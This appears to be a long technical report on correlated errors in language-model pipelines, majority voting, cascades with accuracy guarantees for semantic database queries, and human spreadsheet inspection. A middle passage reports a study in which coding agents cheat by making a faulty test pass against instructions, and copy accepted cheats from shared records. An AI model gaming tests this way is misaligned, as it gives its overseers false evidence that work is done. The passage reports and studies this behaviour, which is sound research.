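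Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Some of the agreement among accurate models may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that are both right will seem to share an error if the key is wrong.

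This measure matters for call A, which can return many different wrong amounts. Call B has only two labels, so two wrong answers always agree. What matters there is how often two models are wrong on the same row:

chance that both are wrong = *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

This version assumes that both models have the same error rate *p*. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use the general form in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They studied 15 open models, reading each model's verdict on a claim from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when they used a second method to read the verdicts.

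They call the benefit of mixing families largely illusory, which may be too pessimistic for accurate models. Their figures imply that each model wrongly accepted around a fifth of the false claims, and at that rate two models often fail together by chance. If each model had an error rate of 5% and their errors were independent, both would be wrong only 0.25% of the time. If the same correlations held at that error rate, mixing families would reduce joint errors from about 2.0% to 1.5%, which is a useful reduction but still leaves six times as many joint errors as independence would.

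In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated that *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r* are worth *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in 9% of cases. If *r* stays the same, adding judges can't raise the number of independent votes above 1/*r*. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters are worth only about ten.

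Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many sentences that people disagree on. The correlation between errors might be lower on questions with clear answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall to shared difficulty, but it measures difficulty by human disagreement, which may miss what is hard for a model.

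Other tasks give higher figures. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, against 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models' trading calls had a correlation of 0.96, so together they count as only 1.03 independent votes. A surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once, so these figures are probably a poor guide to reading complaints. But human forecasters face the same surprises, so the comparison with them is more informative than the 0.77 alone.

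### What a majority vote can remove

Suppose three calls label the same complaint, and the sheet uses the majority answer. If each call is wrong with probability *p* = 5% and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when at least two calls are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, or about 0.7%.

Now let a fifth of the errors be shared. In 1% of rows, all the calls fail together, and independent errors bring each call's total back to 5%:

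| Votes per row | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, a fifth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 1.0% |

The first two extra votes are worth having even when calls share errors, because they cut the number of wrong labels per 1,000 from 50 to about 15. But ten of those 15 would stay wrong no matter how many votes were added.

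A fifth is probably optimistic for repeated calls to one model. In *Humanity's First Exam*, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong in all six tries. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where models stood in for individual voters, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters. Five runs were no more accurate than one for the groups the models represented worst.

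Repeating a call and taking the majority vote can increase the number of errors, because voting picks the model's most common answer, which helps only where that answer is right. Suppose call B's 2% error rate comes mainly from 30 ambiguous complaints, which it mislabels 60% of the time, while it mislabels only 0.2% of the rest. One call per complaint then gives about 20 wrong labels. With a very large number of votes, the majority is wrong on all 30 ambiguous complaints and right on all the others, so the number of wrong labels rises to 30.

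Agreement between repeated answers is weak evidence that they are right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed runs in which 53 students put each question to a model 50 times. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases that answer was wrong. For GPT-4.1-mini, the model behind Excel's COPILOT function, the share of consistent answers that were wrong was 36% to 43% without step-by-step reasoning. These are older models on very hard questions, so the error rates would be much lower for complaints. Ding found that agreement was somewhat informative in every test, but least informative for the model that agreed with itself most.

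When different models vote, weak models can also outvote a strong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting provides no way to identify which one.

A vote can't produce an answer that none of the voters gave. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy. A calculation based on correlations between pairs of models predicted less than half as many joint failures. A few of the 17 may be due to errors in the reference answers, but the pattern resembles Knight and Leveson's, with nearly everyone failing on a small set of inputs.

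### Reliable circuits from unreliable parts

John von Neumann (1956) showed in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* that redundancy can make a long computation reliable even if every part sometimes fails, including the parts that correct errors. In his design, a bundle of wires carries each signal. After each operation, a restoring stage shuffles the wires, groups them in threes and passes on each group's majority value.

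If a share *w* of the wires is wrong and each majority component fails with probability *e*, the share that is wrong afterwards is

*e* + (1 − 2*e*)(3*w*² − 2*w*³)

With *e* = 1%, a bundle with 10% of its wires wrong improves to 3.7%, then 1.4%, then 1.1%. The error rate never gets below 1%, but this doesn't matter because the signal is whatever most of the wires carry. Leverentz and Thomas (2018) summarise the result in *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, writing that the probability of error goes to zero with enough redundancy.

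The restoring stage is designed to suppress errors after every operation, before they can build up, whereas masking in an ordinary chain suppresses them only by chance. The restoring stage depends on the wires failing independently. A missing rule in a prompt is like a fault in the circuit diagram, which every wire in the bundle would reproduce.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a similar remedy, *reliability amplification*, for systems that combine many model calls. In such systems, small error rates add up over many calls, especially when the results are combined at several levels. His method is meant to restore reliability at each level by running several copies and combining their answers. Like von Neumann's design, it removes only the failures that the copies don't share.

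### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most impressive success of voting so far, a system called MAKER that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER used GPT-4.1-mini to choose each move in a separate step, and every move was correct.

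For each move, the system kept asking until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If a call is wrong with probability *p* and all wrong calls give the same answer, the right answer wins a race to a lead of *k* votes with probability

1/(1 + (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ)

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly what the researchers saw for short replies, making one call per move would produce about 1,000 errors over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, and the chance of any error in the whole run to about 0.1%.

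This worked because the steps had unusual properties. Each had exactly one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could count votes by comparing text. The prompt contained a complete rule for choosing the next move, so no step required judgment. Each call received only the current position and the previous move, so a long history could not cause errors. Most importantly, the errors behaved like random noise. In two trial runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step was wrong both times.

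Even here, one step needed 18 votes. In the published wrong answers for that step, the model had read a list of disks from the wrong end and proposed the same illegal move. But it wrote the resulting position in two different ways, so the votes for one mistake were split between two answers. If the wrong answers had matched, the vote would have been closer.

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted. When they let a program repair the format instead, more steps got wrong answers in both of the first two votes. Bad formatting was often a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. If call A returns "200 pounds" after an instruction to give only a number, it may be safer to repeat the call than to delete "pounds", although one puzzle is weak evidence.

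Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short ordinary program can solve the puzzle, which they chose to test reliability. This limits what MAKER proves about the example workbook. Call A is fairly close to the puzzle's conditions when a complaint names one clear sum, but Call B often isn't, because it requires interpreting the complaint and the rules. If Call B's prompt omits the 30-day limit, voting will return "valid" for an old purchase, however large a winning margin the user requires.

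### Mistakes that spread by example

Calls can also come to share a mistake because they see one another's work. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 20,111 agents in 17 experiments. Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but one test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

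In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents who saw a cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison may exaggerate the influence of example, because some problems were probably easier to cheat on than others. The better evidence comes from an experiment in which Vaid controlled what the record contained:

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | Cheated with one |
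|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that a different Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

Rejected cheats still did harm. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw the record cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat serves as both permission and a demonstration. Rejection removes the permission but leaves the working code there to copy.

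Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing carried an "accepted" label. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it rose to 12% instead. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

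This can happen in column F only if someone shows call B the finished rows above as examples, to make the labels more consistent. A wrong label in F43 could then influence the label of every later complaint of the same kind. The effect might be weaker than in Vaid's experiments, because a wrong label doesn't help a call pass a test. A user who finds the mistake should still correct the label itself, because writing "wrong" beside it would leave the bad example in call B's input.

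## Errors in data queries, weighted by what depends on them

In the example workbook, each label in column F affects one row of the total. A database query can attach one label to hundreds of records, so two equally likely mistakes can do very different amounts of damage. An average such as "2% of labels are wrong" doesn't show how many records each wrong label affects.

### Queries that a model helps to answer

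A *semantic operator* is a step in a database query that a model carries out from an instruction in ordinary language. *Semantic Operators* (2024) introduced the idea, along with a system called LOTUS. A semantic filter keeps the rows that meet a condition, such as "the review reports a battery fire". A semantic join pairs rows from two tables when the model judges that they match, for instance a research paper and a dataset it uses. A semantic map writes a new value for every row, as calls A and B do. Other operators in the paper rank, group or summarise rows.

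Each operator has a slow reference method that defines the right answer. For a filter, a strong model reads every row. For a join, it reads every possible pair, so matching 1,000 complaints with 500 products takes 500,000 calls. To make fewer of these calls, LOTUS and similar systems use a faster method for most cases, which adds errors that the reference method would not make.

### Five reviews and 150 orders

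*When Plans Change Answers* (Kim, 2026) gives a small example. A shop wants to contact everyone who bought a product if any review of that product reports a battery fire. A cheap model reads five reviews and gives the probability that each one reports a fire. The query accepts reviews with a probability of at least 50% and joins them to the orders for the same product. The number of orders for a review's product is that review's *fan-out*, the number of output items that depend on it.

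| Review | Probability of a fire report | Decision | Chance of error | Orders (fan-out) | Expected wrong orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | accept | 2% | 2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 90% | accept | 10% | 40 | 4 |
| 3 | 60% | accept | 40% | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 30% | reject | 30% | 100 | 30 |
| 5 | 5% | reject | 5% | 3 | 0.15 |

*Recall* is the share of the right items that a query finds, and *precision* is the share of the items it finds that are right. The three accepted reviews contain 0.98 + 0.90 + 0.60 = 2.48 expected fire reports, and the two rejected ones contain 0.35. If each review counts equally, the expected recall is 2.48 / (2.48 + 0.35), or 0.88.

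But the shop contacts customers, so it needs recall per order. The accepted reviews lead to 40.96 expected correct orders, and the rejected ones would have led to another 30.15. Recall per order is therefore only 0.58, and review 4 accounts for nearly all of the loss. Precision is 0.87 per order, close to the 0.83 per review.

Suppose the shop sends review 4 to a stronger model, the judge, which Kim assumes is always right. Recall per order rises to 0.998. Review 3 is the most likely of the five to be wrong, but sending it instead would cost the same and leave recall at 0.58.

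With so few reviews, 0.58 is an average that the shop would never see. There is a 70% chance that review 4 doesn't report a fire and the query misses almost nothing, and a 30% chance that it does and the query finds only about 30% of the right orders. As Kim notes, the estimate becomes accurate when many decisions contribute to the result.

### What a check is worth

The general rule multiplies each decision's chance of error by the number of outputs that depend on it, then adds the products:

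expected wrong outputs = sum over all decisions of (chance of error × dependent outputs)

The number of dependent outputs does the same job here as sensitivity along a path does in a spreadsheet.

The shop can also use the rule to decide which items to check. Suppose a call to the judge costs 50 units, and avoiding one wrong order is worth 10 units to the shop. Checking review 4 removes 30 expected wrong orders, worth 300 units, so the shop should send it to the judge. Checking review 2 is worth 40 units and checking review 3 only 20, so the shop should leave both to the cheap model. A simpler policy of sending the judge every review with a probability between 20% and 80% would waste a call on review 3.

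Later steps can reduce an error's weight. Suppose a second filter keeps only orders whose notes mention the same defect. It would keep 20 of review 4's 100 orders, each with a 90% chance of being correct. Rejecting review 4 then puts 20 × 0.9 = 18 correct orders at risk instead of 100, and the expected loss falls from 30 orders to 0.3 × 18 = 5.4. The check is now worth 54 units, barely more than it costs.

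A later filter can remove an order that an earlier one wrongly accepted, but it can't restore one that the earlier filter wrongly rejected, so recall falls with every filter. If two filters each find 95% of the right orders and their errors are independent, together they find about 90%. Kim concludes that an early filter can accept doubtful cases if strict, independent filters follow it.

Kim tested the rule only in simulations, on 2,000 invented reviews at a time. Choosing checks by weight took 87 calls to the judge on average, compared with 688 for the best policy that used a fixed band of probabilities. Both policies reached the target of 90% precision and recall, and weighting cost 81% less. But the doubtful reviews in this simulation had no more orders than the others. When the doubtful reviews were exactly the ones with the most orders, the fixed band already caught them, and weighting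 saved only about 1%. The simulations also assumed that errors were independent and that the judge was perfect.

### Confidence that matches the error rate

All of this requires *calibrated* confidence. Among the reviews that the model gives a 30% probability of reporting a fire, about 30% should report one. When Kim simulated an overconfident model, the rule predicted a precision of 0.98, but the true precision was 0.87. A hundred correctly labelled reviews, chosen with probability proportional to their fan-out, were enough to remove this bias on average.

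Kim had in mind models like Jev, a commercial product released in September 2026 that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release. It reports that confidence was less informative on cases designed to mislead the model, where a user would need it most. It also reports that the stronger judge may repeat the cheap model's confident errors, so asking the judge gains little.

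In *ACTIS*, Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of two cheap models on real text. GPT-5.6 Luna scored up to 56% of the records in a dataset at exactly 0 or 1. Kim's rule would never send such a record to the judge, however many outputs depended on it, because the score implies no chance of error. The much smaller Llama-3.2-1B instead gave scores that were far too high on average. In a set of 10,000 reviews, about 6% met the condition, but its scores averaged about 68%, compared with 9% for Luna.

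### Accuracy measured against a judge

Most accuracy figures for these systems measure agreement with a *reference judge*, the stronger model or person whose answers count as correct when measuring a cheaper model. These figures can be very misleading if the judge is wrong about an item with many dependents.

Suppose reviews 1, 2 and 4 report fires, so the right answer contains 2 + 40 + 100 = 142 orders. The judge labels four of the five reviews correctly but marks review 4 as not reporting a fire. A query that agrees with the judge on every review has perfect recall when measured against the judge's labels. But it finds only 42 of the 142 orders, a true recall of 0.30, because the one wrong label excludes the 100 orders that depend on review 4.

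A judge's average accuracy may also overstate how well it will perform, because a cheap model sends it the hardest cases. Kim therefore recommends measuring the judge on the cases it will receive and giving more weight to those with many dependents.

Sanmartino, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Stretto Execution Engine for Semantic Data Systems*, tested how much this matters in practice on 15 queries with human labels. Their system, Stretto, normally uses the strongest available model as its judge. Queries tuned this way usually met their targets by the human labels too, but missed them somewhat more often. When the researchers tuned against the human labels instead, even the strongest model sometimes could not reach the target, and Stretto then refused to run the query. Tuning against a model would have hidden this failure. The researchers recommend human labels for high-stakes fields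 such as medicine. Fifteen queries are too few to estimate failure rates reliably.

### Cascades and their promises

A *cascade* uses a cheap model for the clear cases and sends the rest to a strong one. For call B, the cheap model could score each complaint from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be valid. Complaints that score at least 0.9 would be labeled "valid", those below 0.2 would be labeled "not valid", and the rest would go to the strong model. Moving the two thresholds closer together saves calls to the strong model, but raising the lower one rejects more valid complaints, and lowering the upper one accepts more invalid ones.

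To choose the thresholds, the system has the strong model label a sample and compares these labels with the cheap model's scores. It then picks the thresholds that meet the accuracy target with the fewest calls to the strong model. *Prune First, Decide Fast* (2026) describes a database system, JEVDB, that does this with a sample of about 200 pairs and uses Jev as the cheap model.

The sample has to represent the right population. Kim imagines 90 reviews of obscure products, each with a 98% probability of being a correct result and one order, and 10 reviews of popular products, each with an 80% probability and 100 orders. Accepting all of them gives a precision of 96% per review but only 81.5% per order. With a 95% target, a system that samples reviews would accept them all. A system that samples the joined orders would send the popular products' reviews to the judge and reach 99.8% per order.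 In simulations, tuning on reviews met the target for orders in 62% of databases and tuning on joined orders met it in 96%, but the second method cost far more because the models reread each review for every order.

A sample can also be unrepresentative by chance, so several systems guarantee that precision and recall will both reach a target, such as 95%, in all but a small share of runs. The share of runs allowed to miss the target is the *error budget*. Precision and recall are measured against the strong model's answers, so the guarantee can hold even when those answers are wrong.

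### An audit of 42 benchmarks

Marchant and colleagues tested whether such promises hold. They used 42 benchmarks, each a combination of a dataset, a question and a cheap model. On each one, they ran every tuning method 1,000 times with new samples and counted how often the result missed its target. They called a guarantee unsound only if the failure rate exceeded the budget by more than chance could plausibly explain. The budget in these results is 5%:

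| Method | Unsound at a 70% target | Unsound at a 95% target | Average failure rate where unsound, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 71.4% of benchmarks | 90.5% | 86% |
| ScaleDoc | 16.7% | 64.3% | 38% |
| BARGAIN | 0% | 0% | – |
| ACTIS | 0% | 0% | – |

LOTUS often fell far short of its targets. At the 95% target, the lower of its precision and recall had a median of 0.60. ScaleDoc's guarantee covers only F1, a combined score of precision and recall, so the audit tested it on F1. Its median F1 was 0.945, just short of the target, but its worst was 0.09.

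*Semantic Operators* had reported that LOTUS's guarantees held across repeated trials, but its default settings were easier to meet, with a 90% target and a 20% error budget. Sanmartino and colleagues also got much milder results when they rebuilt LOTUS's tuning method inside their own system, where about 7.6% of queries missed the recall target and 7.1% missed the precision target. Their targets ranged from 50% to 90%, but the lower targets can't fully explain the difference, since the audit found LOTUS unsound on most benchmarks even at 70%. Marchant and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had rewritten LOTUS's tuning code to run faster, so an independent repetition would be useful. Still, the faults they describe are in the published methods and code, so anyone can check for them.

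One fault in LOTUS is that a lucky streak can make it underestimate its uncertainty, which it estimates from how much the labels in the sample vary. If the ten highest-scoring records in the sample all meet the condition, their labels don't vary, so LOTUS treats a precision of 100% as certain. But a group with a true precision of 80% would produce ten such records in a row about 11% of the time.

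Trying many thresholds also raises the risk of accepting a bad one. If 20 bad thresholds each had an independent 5% chance of passing a test, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Real thresholds are tested on the same sample, so the risk is smaller, but it still needs a correction. ScaleDoc doesn't correct for it, and LOTUS has no adequate correction for its lower threshold.

The other faults are simpler. LOTUS samples high-scoring records more often, so each of them should get less weight afterwards, but the released code skips this step when it sets the upper threshold. ScaleDoc's tuning procedure ignores the error budget, so a user who asks for a 1% failure rate gets the same procedure as one who asks for 10%. Marchant and colleagues did not test how much each fault contributed to the failures.

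### How ACTIS keeps its promise

ACTIS tests values of the lower threshold in a fixed order, starting where the cheap model rejects nothing, then rising step by step and stopping at the first value that fails the test. Recall can only fall as this threshold rises, so all the bad values come after the good ones. ACTIS can choose a bad value only if the first bad one passes, which happens in at most 2.5% of runs, half of the 5% budget. The other half covers the upper threshold, which ACTIS lowers step by step in a similar way.

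ACTIS also has the strong model label records in batches, and stops when more labels would cost more than they are likely to save. Repeating an ordinary test after every batch would give a bad threshold many chances to pass by luck. One version of ACTIS avoids this with a test that works like a series of bets. A player starts with £1 and bets, label by label, that the threshold is good. If the threshold is bad, the bets are at best fair, and the chance of ever turning £1 into £40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. This version accepts the threshold only if the player reaches £40, so checking after every batch doesn't raise the chance of accepting a bad threshold above 2.5%.

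The default version uses an approximate test that needs fewer labels, along with three safeguards against early lucky streaks. Without the safeguards, its guarantee was unsound on 7.1% of the benchmarks at the 95% target.

A sound guarantee requires more calls to the strong model. On the set of 10,000 reviews with GPT-5.6 Luna as the cheap model, ACTIS sent 33% of the records to the strong model, BARGAIN 65% and LOTUS 7%. Meeting the target would have required sending 10% even if all the right labels were known in advance, so some of LOTUS's savings came from giving worse answers. With Llama-3.2-1B as the cheap model, ACTIS sent 98%, so the cascade saved very few calls. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) found a similar limit for other methods, whose costs converged as the target rose to 95% because the hardest queries left no room for savings.

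### Measuring the whole query

A query that combines several filters may miss its target even if every filter meets its own. Sanmartino and colleagues give the example of one filter for medical images with signs of pneumonia and another for images with signs of lung cancer. Suppose 1,000 images show pneumonia and 100 of these also show cancer. A pneumonia filter that misses 50 images has a recall of 95%. But if cancer makes pneumonia harder to recognise, all 50 could be among the 100 that show both, and a doctor looking for patients with both diseases would miss half of them.

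Stretto therefore measures the final result. It runs about 100 sampled rows through every available version of every step and records the outputs. From these records it can compute what any combination of versions would have returned and compare that with the result of using the strongest model throughout. Stretto does the ordinary joins first and samples from the joined rows, so a review with 100 orders has 100 chances to enter the sample. As a result, its accuracy figures account for fan-out without a separate calculation.

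Measuring the whole query can also save money. For an overall recall of 90%, an even split requires about 95% from each of two filters. If one filter is nearly perfect, the other needs only 90% and can use a cheaper model. In the researchers' tests, splitting the target evenly took 19% longer to run than Stretto's method. Assuming that the filters' errors were independent was sometimes faster but missed at least one target on three of the five datasets. About 7% of queries with four semantic operators missed each target, when the guarantee allowed 5%. The independence assumption did only modest harm in these tests, but the queries were not chosen to have related conditions like pneumonia and cancer.

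Marchant and colleagues object that Stretto chooses a combination and evaluates it on the same sample, which makes the combination look better than it is. In Stretto's own tests, about 95% of queries still met their targets, as promised.

### Weights in the example workbook

H1 adds up money, so the weight of a label in column F is the amount of the claim. Kim leaves totals to future work, but multiplying the chance of error by the amount is a natural extension. Suppose one complaint claims £2,000 and has a 10% chance of being mislabelled, while another claims £40 and has a 45% chance. The expected errors are £200 and £18. If a clerk's check costs £1 and the company will pay 1p to remove each pound of expected error, checking the first label is worth £2 and checking the second is worth 18p. The clerk should therefore check the first complaint but not the second, even though the first label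 is much more likely to be right.

Call B returns a label without a probability. If the company treats all labels as equally likely to be wrong, it can rank them for checking only by amount, much as auditors sample by monetary value.

For a total, the weighted sum measures how much money is in the wrong place, which can be far more than the error in the total. With 1,000 claims of £200 each and a 2% error rate in column F, the weighted sum is £4,000, but the total in H1 is only £800 too low because some of the errors cancel.

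The weights themselves depend on call A. If it drops a zero from a £2,000 claim, the row shows £200 and gets a tenth of the weight it should. Weighting by amount is also a poor policy if the company uses column F to decide whom to pay, because the clerk would rarely read small claims, and most of the remaining mistakes would affect customers with small claims.

Checking cells with many dependents should often come before checking any single complaint. If there is a 1% chance that the refund rules in J2 are out of date, and outdated rules would make call B accept 100 invalid claims of £200, the expected error is £200, the same as for the doubtful £2,000 claim. Checking call C is even more important, because a 1% chance that it adds a zero to a reserve of £120,000 gives an expected error of £10,800. A person can check for that by comparing H2 with H1.

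## What people find when they inspect cell by cell

Sending a clerk to the right cell helps only if the clerk notices the error. The *detection rate* is the share of existing errors that a check finds. Panko averaged nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants in total, and found a detection rate of about 60% for people who read through a spreadsheet looking for errors. People get 95% to 99% of cells right when they write them, so they are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them.

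Programmers ran into this problem first. Most advice on inspecting spreadsheets adapts a method that IBM published for software in 1976.

### How a Fagan inspection works

Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, recommends a team of four: the program's designer, the programmer who wrote it, someone who tests it, and a moderator, preferably from another project. The work has five steps:

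1. *Overview.* The designer explains the program to the team. Fagan requires this for designs but not for finished code.
2. *Preparation.* Each member studies the material alone, with a checklist of common errors and the clues that give them away.
3. *Inspection.* One member paraphrases the program aloud, piece by piece, and the others look for errors. The moderator writes each one down, and nobody tries to solve it yet.
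4. *Rework.* The author fixes the errors.
5. *Follow-up.* The moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

Fagan noticed that teams found fewer errors after about two hours, so he limited sessions to that length and to two a day. His teams covered about 150 lines of code an hour. Later practice is stricter, and Aurigemma and Panko give a limit of about 100 statements per session.

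The evidence for inspecting slowly comes mostly from company records. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) cites one set in which inspectors found errors in 1.6% of lines of code at 50 lines an hour but in 0.6% at 200 lines an hour. Inspectors may have moved faster through code that looked simple and had fewer errors, so speed probably explains only part of the difference.

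Fagan reports that inspections of one insurance company's program found 82% of its errors. Tests found the rest, and no more appeared in six months of use. The 82% leaves out any errors that nobody found. One round of team inspection more typically finds 60% to 80% of errors.

Panko wants the overview meeting for spreadsheets too, because a spreadsheet's purpose is rarely clear from its formulas. But companies seldom inspect spreadsheets in detail, and when they do, they usually have one person read a lot of material quickly.

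### One reader and three readers

In Panko (1999), *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight *seeded errors*, which are errors the experimenter plants to measure how many a check finds. Working alone, the students found 63% of them. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, and the groups found 83%.

If three independent readers each miss 37% of the errors, the chance that all three miss a given error is 0.37³, or about 5%. Together they should find about 95%.

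The meetings explain almost none of the gap. The groups found no errors that their members hadn't already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found. Merging the three members' separate lists would therefore have given almost the same 83%.

The likely explanation is that some errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose each reader has an 80% chance of finding each of six errors and a 12% chance of finding each of the other two. The average is still 63%, but three readers together would find 99% of the easy errors and only 32% of the hard ones, or 82% overall. An error that one reader misses is probably a hard one, so the next reader will probably miss it too.

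Software inspectors show the same pattern. In one experiment that Panko cites, individuals found 23% of seeded errors and the average team of three found 44%. A team of three would be expected to find 54% if its members missed errors independently.

Extra readers are still worth having, and they help most with the hard errors. With the invented rates above, going from one reader to three raises detection of hard errors from 12% to 32%. In Panko's experiment, too, the benefit was largest for the types of error that individuals had most trouble finding.

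The readers may not need to meet. Fagan's teams found most of their errors in the meeting, but his participants had prepared by trying to understand the program, whereas Panko's students had already searched for errors alone. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a literature survey in which inspection meetings delayed projects by an average of two weeks. Three people who read a spreadsheet separately and combine their lists would probably do about as well as a group that meets. They might still want to discuss which of the reported errors are real.

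### The kind of error matters

The best evidence on different kinds of error is a 2004 experiment by Warren Anderson, which Aurigemma and Panko describe in detail. Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and had 65 people inspect it. They had used spreadsheets for 6.8 years on average. He also ran 11 checking programs, which search a spreadsheet for suspicious cells. These are seven of the 15 errors:

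| Seeded error | Found by people | Flagged by software |
|---|---|---|
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Formula calculates in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Typing mistake in the data | 32% | 0% |
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Mistake in a VLOOKUP formula | 6% | 9% |
| Date fault of the "year 2000" type | 2% | 36% |

People found 37% of the 15 errors and software found 27%. No participant found every error. Three readers working independently would together find about 66% of these errors, compared with 75% if every error had the same 37% chance of being found.

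A wrong amount from call A most resembles a typing mistake in the data, which two thirds of the inspectors missed and no program flagged. An answer like "200 pounds" is a number stored as text, an error that programs are far better at catching than people are.

Panko warns that people are especially bad at detecting omissions, above all when the author misunderstood the situation. In Anderson's results, people found the missing variable more often than any other error, which seems to contradict Panko, but a reader who understands a formula can see that it lacks a term. A whole rule or cost missing from the sheet is harder to notice because no cell looks wrong. *For the record* (2026), a review of research on AI-drafted medical notes, makes the same point that a reader has to recognise what is absent to find an omission.

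### Seeded errors and natural ones

Anderson's software scores were modest, but checking programs did better in other tests. In Nixon and O'Hara's test with 17 seeded errors, the two best programs caught 84% and 80%. Based on these figures, a company might reasonably replace human readers with software.

Aurigemma and Panko tested this on errors that people had made by accident. They used 44 of the income statements that students had built from a word problem, which contained 97 errors. Students inspected the spreadsheets, one student per spreadsheet, without knowing whether there were any errors, and found 54 of them (56%). Five others ran Excel's own error checker and Spreadsheet Professional on the same spreadsheets. They knew where the errors were and only had to judge whether each program had flagged them in a way that was even slightly useful. They recorded five useful flags out of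 970 opportunities (0.5%).

The programs failed because most of the errors were wrong plans, which rarely show in the formula. People also had more trouble with these errors, detecting 48% of them compared with 69% of the slips in carrying out a correct plan. The later journal version, Aurigemma and Panko (2014), *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Static Analysis Programs Versus Manual Inspection*, reports that the programs did very poorly in every category of error.

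Some evidence favors software. Of the errors that Powell and colleagues found in 50 working spreadsheets, about 80% were first found with software and only 18% by a person reading the remaining formulas. More than half of that 80% came from maps of the spreadsheet's structure, which Aurigemma and Panko did not test and which a person still has to interpret. The 80% also covers only errors that were found, so if quick human reading missed most of the wrong plans, software would look better than it was. "Almost useless" therefore fairly describes the automatic flags in two programs on student spreadsheets, but not every tool.

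A detection rate depends on the errors as well as on the check, so this result matters for every study that seeds errors. People who plant errors tend to choose ones that are easy to define, and checking programs look for the same ones. Neither Anderson nor Nixon and O'Hara chose their errors to match how often people make each kind. This may not distort the average much for human readers, who found 56% of natural errors and usually find about 60% of seeded ones. For software, the detection rate fell from as much as 84% on seeded errors to less than 1% on natural ones. A high score on seeded errors is therefore weak evidence for a new checking method until someone has also tried it on natural errors.

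### Confident readers and rare errors

Panko's students were overconfident when they inspected alone. He explains that people know about the errors they catch but not the ones they miss. Each catch feels like progress, though it is also a sign that the sheet contains errors. Experience doesn't help much. In one study that Panko cites, experienced spreadsheet users finished sooner than beginners but found no more errors.

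A tool can add to the overconfidence. In *Auditing spreadsheets*, Schalkwijk, Hermans and colleagues (2016) showed eight professional auditors a program that colours sheets green, orange or red by risk. One auditor said a green sheet "will be correct".

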